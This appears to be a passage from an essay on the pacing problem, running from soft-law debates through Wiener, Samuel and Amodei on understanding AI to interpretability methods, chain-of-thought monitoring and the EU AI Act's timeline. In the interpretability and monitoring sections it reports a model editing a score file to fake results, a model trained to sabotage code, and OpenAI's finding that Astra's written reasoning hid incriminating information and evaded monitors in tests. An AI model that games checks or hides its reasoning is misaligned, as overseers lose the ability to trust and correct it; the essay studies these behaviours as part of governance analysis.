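Thierer thinks the pacing problem is real and gives three causes. Inventors combine existing technologies into new ones, people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and governments have become less able to adapt. He believes the problem is pushing governments from formal regulation towards soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidelines without direct legal force. He expects society to adapt to new technologies as it has before, by muddling through. He objects to scholars who call for early control without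 saying what it should consist of, and to proposals for new agencies that would regulate hypothetical harms.

He also equates Collingridge's dilemma with the pacing problem and takes it to imply early control as the solution. This is unfair to Collingridge, who recommended small steps and quick corrections, which is close to muddling through. The two would probably disagree about technologies that nobody can introduce in small steps. Collingridge thought society should avoid adopting them.

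The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson goes further in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), arguing that new technologies repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and discourages experiments. He would rely on the common law, the general rules that judges develop from case to case, even for generative AI and deepfakes. He concludes that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it", because forecasts are unreliable and early laws can lead to biased enforcement or give companies influence over their regulators.

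Marchant and Dickinson could agree on how slow legislatures are and still disagree about what to do, because they differ over whether it is worse to leave a harmful technology without specific rules for several years or to keep a bad rule for much longer. The answer probably depends on the harm. If an advertiser uses a faked video of an actor, a court can award damages and later courts can refine the rule. But courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, so damages are poor protection against a harm that kills many people or costs more than the company responsible could pay.

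The history of workplace accidents also counts against Dickinson's argument, because the employers' defences came from the common law and injured workers needed legislation to get around them. Bennett Moses thinks judges can adapt common-law rules more freely than statutes, but she warns that these rules can become fossilised too.

### Soft law for AI

Marchant wants more oversight of AI than Dickinson does, but he does not think people should wait for legislation. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), written for the Carnegie Council, he argues that soft law is more flexible because an organisation can try a standard and abandon it if it fails, and the standard can apply in more than one country. He recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.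 The example shows how long people can wait for a statute, but not that soft law protected anyone in the meantime.

One objection to soft law is that companies can ignore rules nobody can enforce. Marchant's own research gives this objection some support. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from around the world and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met.

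Marchant replies that enforcement can be indirect. Leading scientific journals refuse to publish stem cell research unless the researchers show they followed agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a company that ignored AI guidelines, or a court could treat a well-established standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Soft law is also not always self-regulation, since governments set up more of the programmes in the database than any other kind of organisation.

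These methods work only if somebody controls something that the company needs. Journals have that power over stem cell scientists, but an AI company can sell its products without publishing a paper. Insurers and large customers might have similar power if they can tell whether the company is complying. Marchant admits that this is difficult because AI systems are hard to see into, and that their complexity makes it harder for outsiders to take a meaningful part in writing the standards. He also concedes that companies have less reason to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, such as one against manipulating users. They may readily accept a technical standard that makes their products work together, but the public has less need for enforcement in that case.

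Earlier experience with codes of conduct supports the same conclusion. In the book Marchant and colleagues edited, Brian Rappert found that codes for scientists had mostly recorded existing practice and had done little to change it. He still thought drafting them was useful, because the discussions raised awareness and helped people agree on who was responsible for what. That may be worthwhile for a new field, but it is much less than a regulator would normally expect from a rule.

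Marchant's other example is self-driving cars, for which more than a dozen governments had issued guidelines. He thinks companies have a reason to comply, which is to avoid formal regulation that could cost them more. But that reason depends on companies believing that a government could pass a binding law reasonably soon. If legislatures are as slow as the pacing problem suggests, soft law that relies on the threat of regulation is weaker.

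## The race to understand AI models, from Wiener to interpretability

Writers on the pacing problem mostly assumed that engineers could explain how a new technology worked, even if legislators were slow to act on the explanation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned this assumption for machines that learn. He argued that people might understand what such a machine was doing only after it had finished, when the knowledge could no longer help them. Wiener's article comes close to being a precedent for the claim that understanding lags behind capability, for which Ogburn left none.

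### Wiener's learning machines

Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. A simple version scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win or lose and how freely the remaining pieces could move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, then plays the move with the highest score. Its opponents find it rigid. A learning version periodically stops to review past games, works out which weights would have best matched winning, and uses those when it resumes play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such a program could beat its programmer.

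The programmer had not chosen the winning weights and might not know why they won. Wiener accepted that people could probably work out the explanation eventually, but they might not do so before the machine had acted. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but brakes too late to avoid hitting it. If people wanted to prevent disasters, he wrote, their understanding of a machine should develop "pari passu" (at the same pace) with its performance.

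He also explained why an off switch might not be enough. People control things through feedback, by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand, because the patient cannot sense the body's position. Similarly, an operator who can stop a machine still needs to find out in time that it should stop. In one of Wiener's examples, a factory owner sets the machinery to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

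Wiener wanted people to make sure they had given a fast machine the purpose they really wanted before they started it, if they could not interrupt it afterwards. He imagined a machine that learned from war games how to fight a nuclear war, since nobody could let it practise on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He also rejected the assumption that putting new powers to use faster is always better, though he did not propose a halt.

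Wiener's bottle factory example shows a weakness in his argument, because the factory's machinery need not be mysterious. The owner could have saved himself by counting his stock, and even a complete explanation of the machinery would not have helped if nobody looked in the warehouse. Wiener used "understanding" both for knowing how a machine reaches its decisions and for noticing what it is doing, but gaps in each need different remedies. He also had little evidence about how fast machines, or people's understanding of them, were improving. One program had outplayed its programmer at one game, but he did not measure either rate.

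### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known learning program for checkers, answered in *Science* that September. According to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion.

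He was right that no magic is involved. Training a neural network is arithmetic from start to finish and requires no will. But Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having a will, because the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he set it to do.

Samuel claimed that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. This is true of even the largest modern model if he meant that the program and the data cause everything a machine does. But if he meant that the programmer must have known what would come out, his own checkers program is a counterexample. He supplied the factors it considered and its method of learning, and it learned to play well enough to beat him.

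The idea of subsidiary intentions is harder to defend for a modern model than for a checkers program. Samuel could print out a short list of weights and read it. The developers of a language model know its training method just as well, but with billions of weights involved, knowing the method gives them little idea of what the model has learned. The model's unexpected results are not malfunctions in Samuel's sense either, because the training program is running as written.

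His point about responsibility holds up better. If a machine has no will of its own, the people who choose its objective and switch it on are responsible for the consequences. Wiener might have agreed, since he later told U.S. News & World Report, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but most of them followed instructions that people had written line by line, so their record was poor evidence about machines that learn.

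### Amodei's race

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made much the same complaint about pace. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses one word over another, and that they are in "a race between interpretability and model intelligence".

Amodei traced several problems to this ignorance. Developers cannot watch a model's behaviour to rule out that it has learned to deceive people, because a deceptive model would behave in ways that mislead them. They can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Opacity also prevents AI from being used for some tasks, such as making mortgage decisions where the law requires lenders to be able to explain them.

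He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would provide something like an MRI scan for AI, a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If such AI arrived that early and the scan took 5 to 10 years, the scan would come roughly two to nine years too late.

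Anthropic set itself the nearer target of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It will be hard to tell whether the company has met it. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method detects. Researchers can instead plant a problem and test whether others can find it. In one Anthropic exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some partly by using interpretability tools. But a flaw that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than a planted one.

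Amodei proposed ways to speed up interpretability research or give it more time. He wanted companies to spend more on the research and more academics to work on it. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making these tests compulsory, because the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. He also supported export controls on advanced chips to China. If these gave the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

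By Amodei's own dates, that lead would cover only the low end of the possible delay. It would also help only if the leading companies chose to wait, and his proposals would not make them. He wrote in 2025 that nobody could stop AI's progress but people could steer it, though by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to pace its development.

### Explaining, predicting and monitoring

Amodei mainly wanted to explain the mechanisms inside a model. Developers and regulators also want to predict what it will do and to monitor its reasoning while it works. It is possible to do one without the others. Sailors predicted tides with tables long before anyone explained them by gravity. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but cannot forecast a particular day's rain two months ahead. A manager can catch fraud by reading an accountant's working, without understanding the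 accountant's brain, provided the working shows what the accountant really did.

Anyone who says that understanding is falling behind should specify which of these they mean, because the recent evidence on each supports a different conclusion.

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. It passes them through a stack of layers that each change the numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next word. Interpretability researchers record the activations partway through and try to work out which patterns stand for which concepts. In early image-recognition models, a single unit sometimes stood for a concept. One unit responded to cars and drew on other units that responded to wheels below the body of the car.

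Language models were harder to interpret. Most units responded to unrelated words, because a model can represent more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts overlap. Researchers call this superposition. To separate the concepts, they used sparse autoencoders, simpler networks that break each activation into a few recurring patterns called features. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

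A label on a feature is a guess until somebody tests it, so researchers change the feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how one feature affects another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they followed the steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin".

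### Swapping a spider for an ant

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study that used these steps to investigate reasoning that a model does not write down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that make a model more likely to say a given word at some later point, whether or not it is about to say it. They took 1,000 prompts and calculated how a small change in the activations at each layer would affect the activations at the last layer, for the current word and every later one. Then they averaged the results:

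J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ) ]

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, h(final) is the activation at the last layer, and E is the average over prompts and text positions. J(ℓ) is a matrix, or table of numbers, that estimates how an activation at layer ℓ tends to affect the model's output. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual last step for scoring words gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix, and they call the set of patterns it picks out the J-space.

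One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model correctly answered 8 without mentioning a spider, but the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. The spider pattern might have played no part in the answer, so the researchers replaced it with the ant pattern and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6.

They repeated the test on 50 questions that each needed an unstated intermediate step. After the swap, the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the ant pattern did not simply contain a trace of "six", because both swaps should then have worked at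 the same depth.

In another check, the researchers used a different method to estimate the pattern for each intermediate concept, then divided the pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

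These experiments are much better evidence than a list of suggestive words, because they show that changing the patterns changes the answer. But the method is less reliable than its best examples suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of France for China that correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked worst for numbers, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or whether the lens had identified the wrong patterns.

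Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the human brain that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that they discussed the work with Anthropic over several rounds and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. This is useful scrutiny but not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and notes that the findings neither show nor rule out that Claude has experiences.

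The lens may be useful for safety. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens listed "manipulation". In a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens listed "fraud" and "secretly" even on ordinary coding requests. In both cases people could tell by other means that something was wrong, so the examples do not show how often the lens would find a problem nobody suspected.

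### Predicting what a model will do

Developers predict a model's behaviour mostly by running it on many tasks and counting how often it behaves in certain ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation that ran GPT-6 Astra, released that September, on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

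A test like this is probably a better guide to the model's work than an exam, because the tasks come from real use, but it can still miss rare events. If a harmful act does not occur in any of n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. For 54,000 tasks, that is 1 in 18,000. A model that acted harmfully at that rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing the test without doing so.

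The calculation also assumes that later tasks will resemble the test tasks, but users give a model new kinds of work after release, and some deliberately try to make it misbehave. It further assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in later use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

The halving of flags suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol, but it doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI can forecast the behaviour of either. To measure that, a company would have to record the rate of flags it expected before release and compare it with the rate it observed afterwards. If the gap kept shrinking from one model to the next, the company would be getting better at prediction.

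### Reading what a model writes down

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can check these steps for signs that the model is about to do something its users would not want. This requires no knowledge of the model's weights.

Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that this writing can replace internal reasoning. When they suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school-level maths problems if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations. If so, developers can see more of what a model is doing by getting it to write out more of its reasoning, without understanding the network any better.

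But a model can also stop writing down what a monitor needs to see. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's report on Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra, the newer model, had more control over what it wrote, was less likely to include incriminating information, and avoided detection in some tests.

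OpenAI based this conclusion largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, and that it found no evidence of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The company still said the results made it important to develop ways of checking a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

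Less monitorable reasoning could also make other safety results harder to interpret. If a monitor relies partly on what a model writes to detect bad behaviour, a model that writes fewer incriminating things will be flagged less often even if it behaves no better. Astra's lower count may still be accurate, since a monitor can also see the commands a model runs and the files it changes, but the comparison is worth checking against evidence that does not depend on the written reasoning.

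Some safety researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more concerned that other companies would copy Astra's looped Transformers and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. This architecture runs a model's activations through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would be soft law, and because it would limit an architecture that makes companies' models more efficient, it would be the kind that Marchant thinks they have less reason to follow.

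According to OpenAI, one kind of understanding got worse between two of its models, which does not fit the usual picture of understanding that advances too slowly. More research into the older model's mechanisms would not have prevented the decline, but designing or training the new model differently might have.

### How complete must an explanation be?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They compared a large AI model to the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of interactions, and doubted that anyone could compress such a system into an explanation a person could follow. They preferred to start from broad patterns in a model's activity to predict and control its behaviour.

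Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found a more practical reason for doubt the same year, when they tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. A simpler method, which finds a single direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, worked better. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This is evidence against one popular tool, but not against looking inside models, because the simpler method also reads their activations.

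The J-space study partly fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice, since it finds a useful level of description without accounting for every weight. It doesn't resolve their doubts about a complete explanation, because the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The lens also works best for concepts the model can express in a single token (a word or part of a word), and its results were mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

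These omissions matter most when the lens finds nothing. A developer has a reason to investigate if the lens lists "fraud" while a model is doing the accounts, but if it lists nothing suspicious, there may still be a problem in the part of the model it cannot read. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If a model became as practised at sabotage as it is at Spanish, the lens might miss the sabotage. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a developer who wanted to guarantee a model's safety would have to rule it out.

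Amodei said that the race was not all or nothing, and that each advance improves people's ability to find problems. This seems reasonable, since a tool that finds half of a model's faults is worth having. But a developer should not release a dangerous model just because the tool found no faults in it.

### Technologies that people used before they could explain them

Developers' ignorance of their own models has more precedent than Amodei allowed when he called it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before scientists worked out the principles of thermodynamics. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before pharmacologists explained how it relieves pain. Amodei himself noted in a footnote that people understand many systems, including economies, in principle but not in detail.

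These examples show that people don't always need to explain a technology to use it well. They need to know what it will do, which they can learn from trials and experience. But learning from experience can be slow, and people can be harmed in the meantime. Aspirin is linked to a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children with flu or chickenpox, but American health authorities did not warn against giving it to them until the early 1980s.

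Aspirin also stays the same drug from one decade to the next, so doctors' experience of it accumulates. AI companies replace their models within months, and experience with one model may be a poor guide to its successor. A company may also run many copies of a model at once, all with the same fault. The precedent of aspirin therefore supports using AI without understanding how it works where mistakes are easy to see and correct, as in transcribing a recording. It gives much less support to letting an AI agent act quickly on its own, the situation that worried Wiener.

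### When greater capability helps

AI models now do some of the work of understanding machines, which Wiener expected people to do. Labeling 30 million features by hand would be impractical, so Anthropic used an AI system to identify what they meant. In August 2026 the company also reported a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research, in which greater capability helped the work.

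If this holds more widely, improvements that make models harder to understand can also help researchers understand them, so the gap between capability and understanding isn't fixed. Amodei's image of a race leaves out this help. But the gap will narrow only if the help grows faster than the difficulty of understanding the models.

Researchers also need to be able to trust the AI systems that help them. They can check a system's claim about the spider pattern fairly easily by making the swap and seeing whether the answer changes. No comparable test exists for a claim that a new model is honest, so they would want to examine how the system reached that conclusion. If the system were a model like Astra, its written reasoning would be less reliable evidence of how it did so.

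## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test and document their models and report serious incidents, even if they cannot fully explain how those models work. Almost every step in the Act's making has a date, so it is a good case for checking what people mean when they say that law lags behind technology. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote in *The closing window for AI governance* that the Act "took over three years to pass while the technology advanced with increasing speed" and would be difficult to amend. The Act did take that long, but it is less clear that the technology caused the delay, and the EU has since amended the Act in eight months.

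### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and left most others alone. This approach works if a product has a definite purpose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can rank job applicants, write a poem or explain a chemical reaction, and OpenAI does not know in advance which a user will want.

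The European Parliament and the national governments therefore agreed to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which applies to developers regardless of how customers use their models. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from two days before the final deal, lists help with making biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

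The main dates are:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 8 December 2023: negotiators agree on a text that includes the new chapter.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force, though most of its duties start later.
- 2 August 2025: duties begin for developers of general-purpose models.
- 27 July 2026: an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force. It moves the start of most high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moves the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
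- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.
- 2 December 2026: a ban that the Omnibus added takes effect, covering AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal questions about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had described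 in Astra two months earlier.

### One law, several lags

Ogburn's method of subtracting one date from another gives very different answers for the AI Act, here in whole months:

| Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | Act in force, August 2024 | 39 |
| Proposal, April 2021 | Power to fine model developers, August 2026 | 63 |
| Proposal, April 2021 | Most high-risk duties, December 2027 | 79 |
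| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Political agreement, December 2023 | 12 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | First duties for model developers, August 2025 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Power to fine model developers, August 2026 | 44 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | First duties for model developers, August 2025 | 28 |

These lags range from one year to more than six and a half. Counting from the proposal measures how long the EU takes to make a law and put it into effect, without reference to the technology. Counting from ChatGPT measures the response to an event, but ChatGPT was a new way of using a kind of model OpenAI had sold access to since 2020, so one could argue for an earlier start. GPT-4 is another possible starting point because it was probably the first model above the threshold that legislators later chose for systemic risk. But they chose that threshold with models like GPT-4 in mind, so this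 start date depends partly on the law whose delay it is meant to measure.

For a year, developers of general-purpose models had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI still signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

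The first duties for model developers took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 20 of those months came after the legislators had decided what to require. The legislators took about 12 months to reach a political agreement. Legal drafting, final votes and publication took almost 8 more, and companies then had a 12-month grace period. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on hard problems by computing for longer before it answers. This exposed a weakness in the Act's test for systemic risk.

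### Why 10^25 operations?

That test counts the floating-point operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains that a FLOP is a basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 of these operations. A computer doing a billion operations a second would take over 300 million years to do that many.

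A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the threshold. With twice as much text, training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the presumption would apply.

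The legislators had practical reasons for counting operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test. More training computation has usually meant greater capability, and a high threshold spares small companies because large training runs are expensive. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission put the cost of reaching 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros and said a handful of companies developed such models. A recital of the Act describes training computation as only one of the relevant approximations for capability and calls the threshold "initial". *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds on similar grounds, as an imperfect starting point for deciding which models need a closer look.

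Experts soon disagreed about whether the 10^25 threshold was too high or too low. Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote the day after the political agreement that it was too high, because he knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others above it. Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that it would cover far more companies than the legislators expected. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he guessed that the French company Mistral had probably reached it already.

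Hacker was describing the models of 2023, while Clark was predicting what would come later, and Clark's prediction has held up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models. If the trend continues, its median forecast is 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, though not all of them would necessarily fall under the Act.

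In 2025 France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold and ease the burden on their own companies, and Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation of 10^26, with periodic reviews. Only two public models had passed that level in April 2025, but the median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81, more than had passed 10^25 when France and Germany sought the change. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore delay the growth in the number of models above it by a few years.

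### Models that compute more when they answer

The threshold also misses models that it arguably should catch. A model can improve its answer by writing a longer chain of thought, or producing many attempts and choosing among them, and neither adds to the computing power counted for training. Bengio and colleagues found that using more computing power this way led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

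In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a developer that trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. If the developer then uses 10,000 times as much computing power to answer questions, the model might perform like one trained with 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold. The Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data, as well as for the first round of training. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the existing thresholds it compares, including the EU's, attaches a duty to the computation a model uses to answer questions.

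Adding that computation to the total would push almost no model over the threshold. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14. If the model writes 10,000 times as much, the answer takes 2 × 10^18, which is one three-millionth of the computation in the earlier example's training run. Counting the computation for every user's answers would make a difference, but that total depends more on a model's popularity than on its capability, and nobody knows it on the day of release.

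Ord suggests that regulators could keep a high threshold for most models and set a lower one, such as 10^24, for models with extra training to make use of long answers. This seems better than a single threshold, although regulators would have to decide how much of that extra training counts.

Some critics who say the threshold is out of date want it raised, and others want it lowered. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer unusual, but also more of the small models that become powerful by generating long answers.

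### Changing the number without a new law

The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so Article 51 lets the Commission change it through a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself. The new number takes effect unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year (European Commission, 2025). This is close to Bennett Moses's recommendation that a statute set a general goal, with details that an expert body can update.

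The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute fell below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A small model that becomes dangerous by answering at length could therefore already come under the rules if the Commission knew about it.

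The Commission has been slow to use its power over the threshold. It planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that included a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one.

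The Commission may have good reasons to hesitate, since companies need to know which rules apply to them and critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. But it has had the legal power to change the threshold since 2024, so leaving it in place is a policy choice, and the threshold's age is poor evidence that law cannot keep up.

A lack of staff may be a more serious obstacle, particularly for judging individual models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Regulators also depend on developers to report their training computation honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check the figures. In November 2026, several civil society groups and the computer scientist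 Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build that capacity.

### Where the time went

The high-risk duties have the longest delay. Their new start date is December 2027, 79 months after the proposal. Making the law took 39 of those months, the original Act's grace period added 24 and the Omnibus added 16. The delay has several causes, and only one of them, technological surprise, fits the claim that AI outran the law.

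ChatGPT only partly surprised the legislators. National governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since late 2021, and the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, already contained rules for general-purpose AI. Extra negotiation over ChatGPT explains at most 12 of the 79 months, because the political agreement came 12 months after its release. It probably explains fewer, because Parliament would have needed some of that time anyway to settle its own position, and its members were also arguing about facial recognition by the police.

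Comparison with other EU laws also suggests that surprise was not the main reason the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took 52 months, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, took 23. Two laws are a small sample, but the GDPR shows that the EU can take this long over a digital law without a technical upheaval like the release of ChatGPT during the process.

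Late technical standards helped delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems after it had passed. These duties are broad, requiring for example that a system be accurate and robust, and companies rely on the standards to learn how to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, cites three reasons in its recitals for postponing the duties: the missing standards, late guidance, and the failure of some member states to set up their national authorities in time.

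Some of the trouble with standards may come from gaps in understanding, because it is hard to specify how robust a system should be if nobody can reliably predict its failures. But a government does not need new science to decide which agencies will enforce a law. There is also little sign that the technology changed too fast for the standards, since software that ranks job applicants was already on the Commission's list in 2021.

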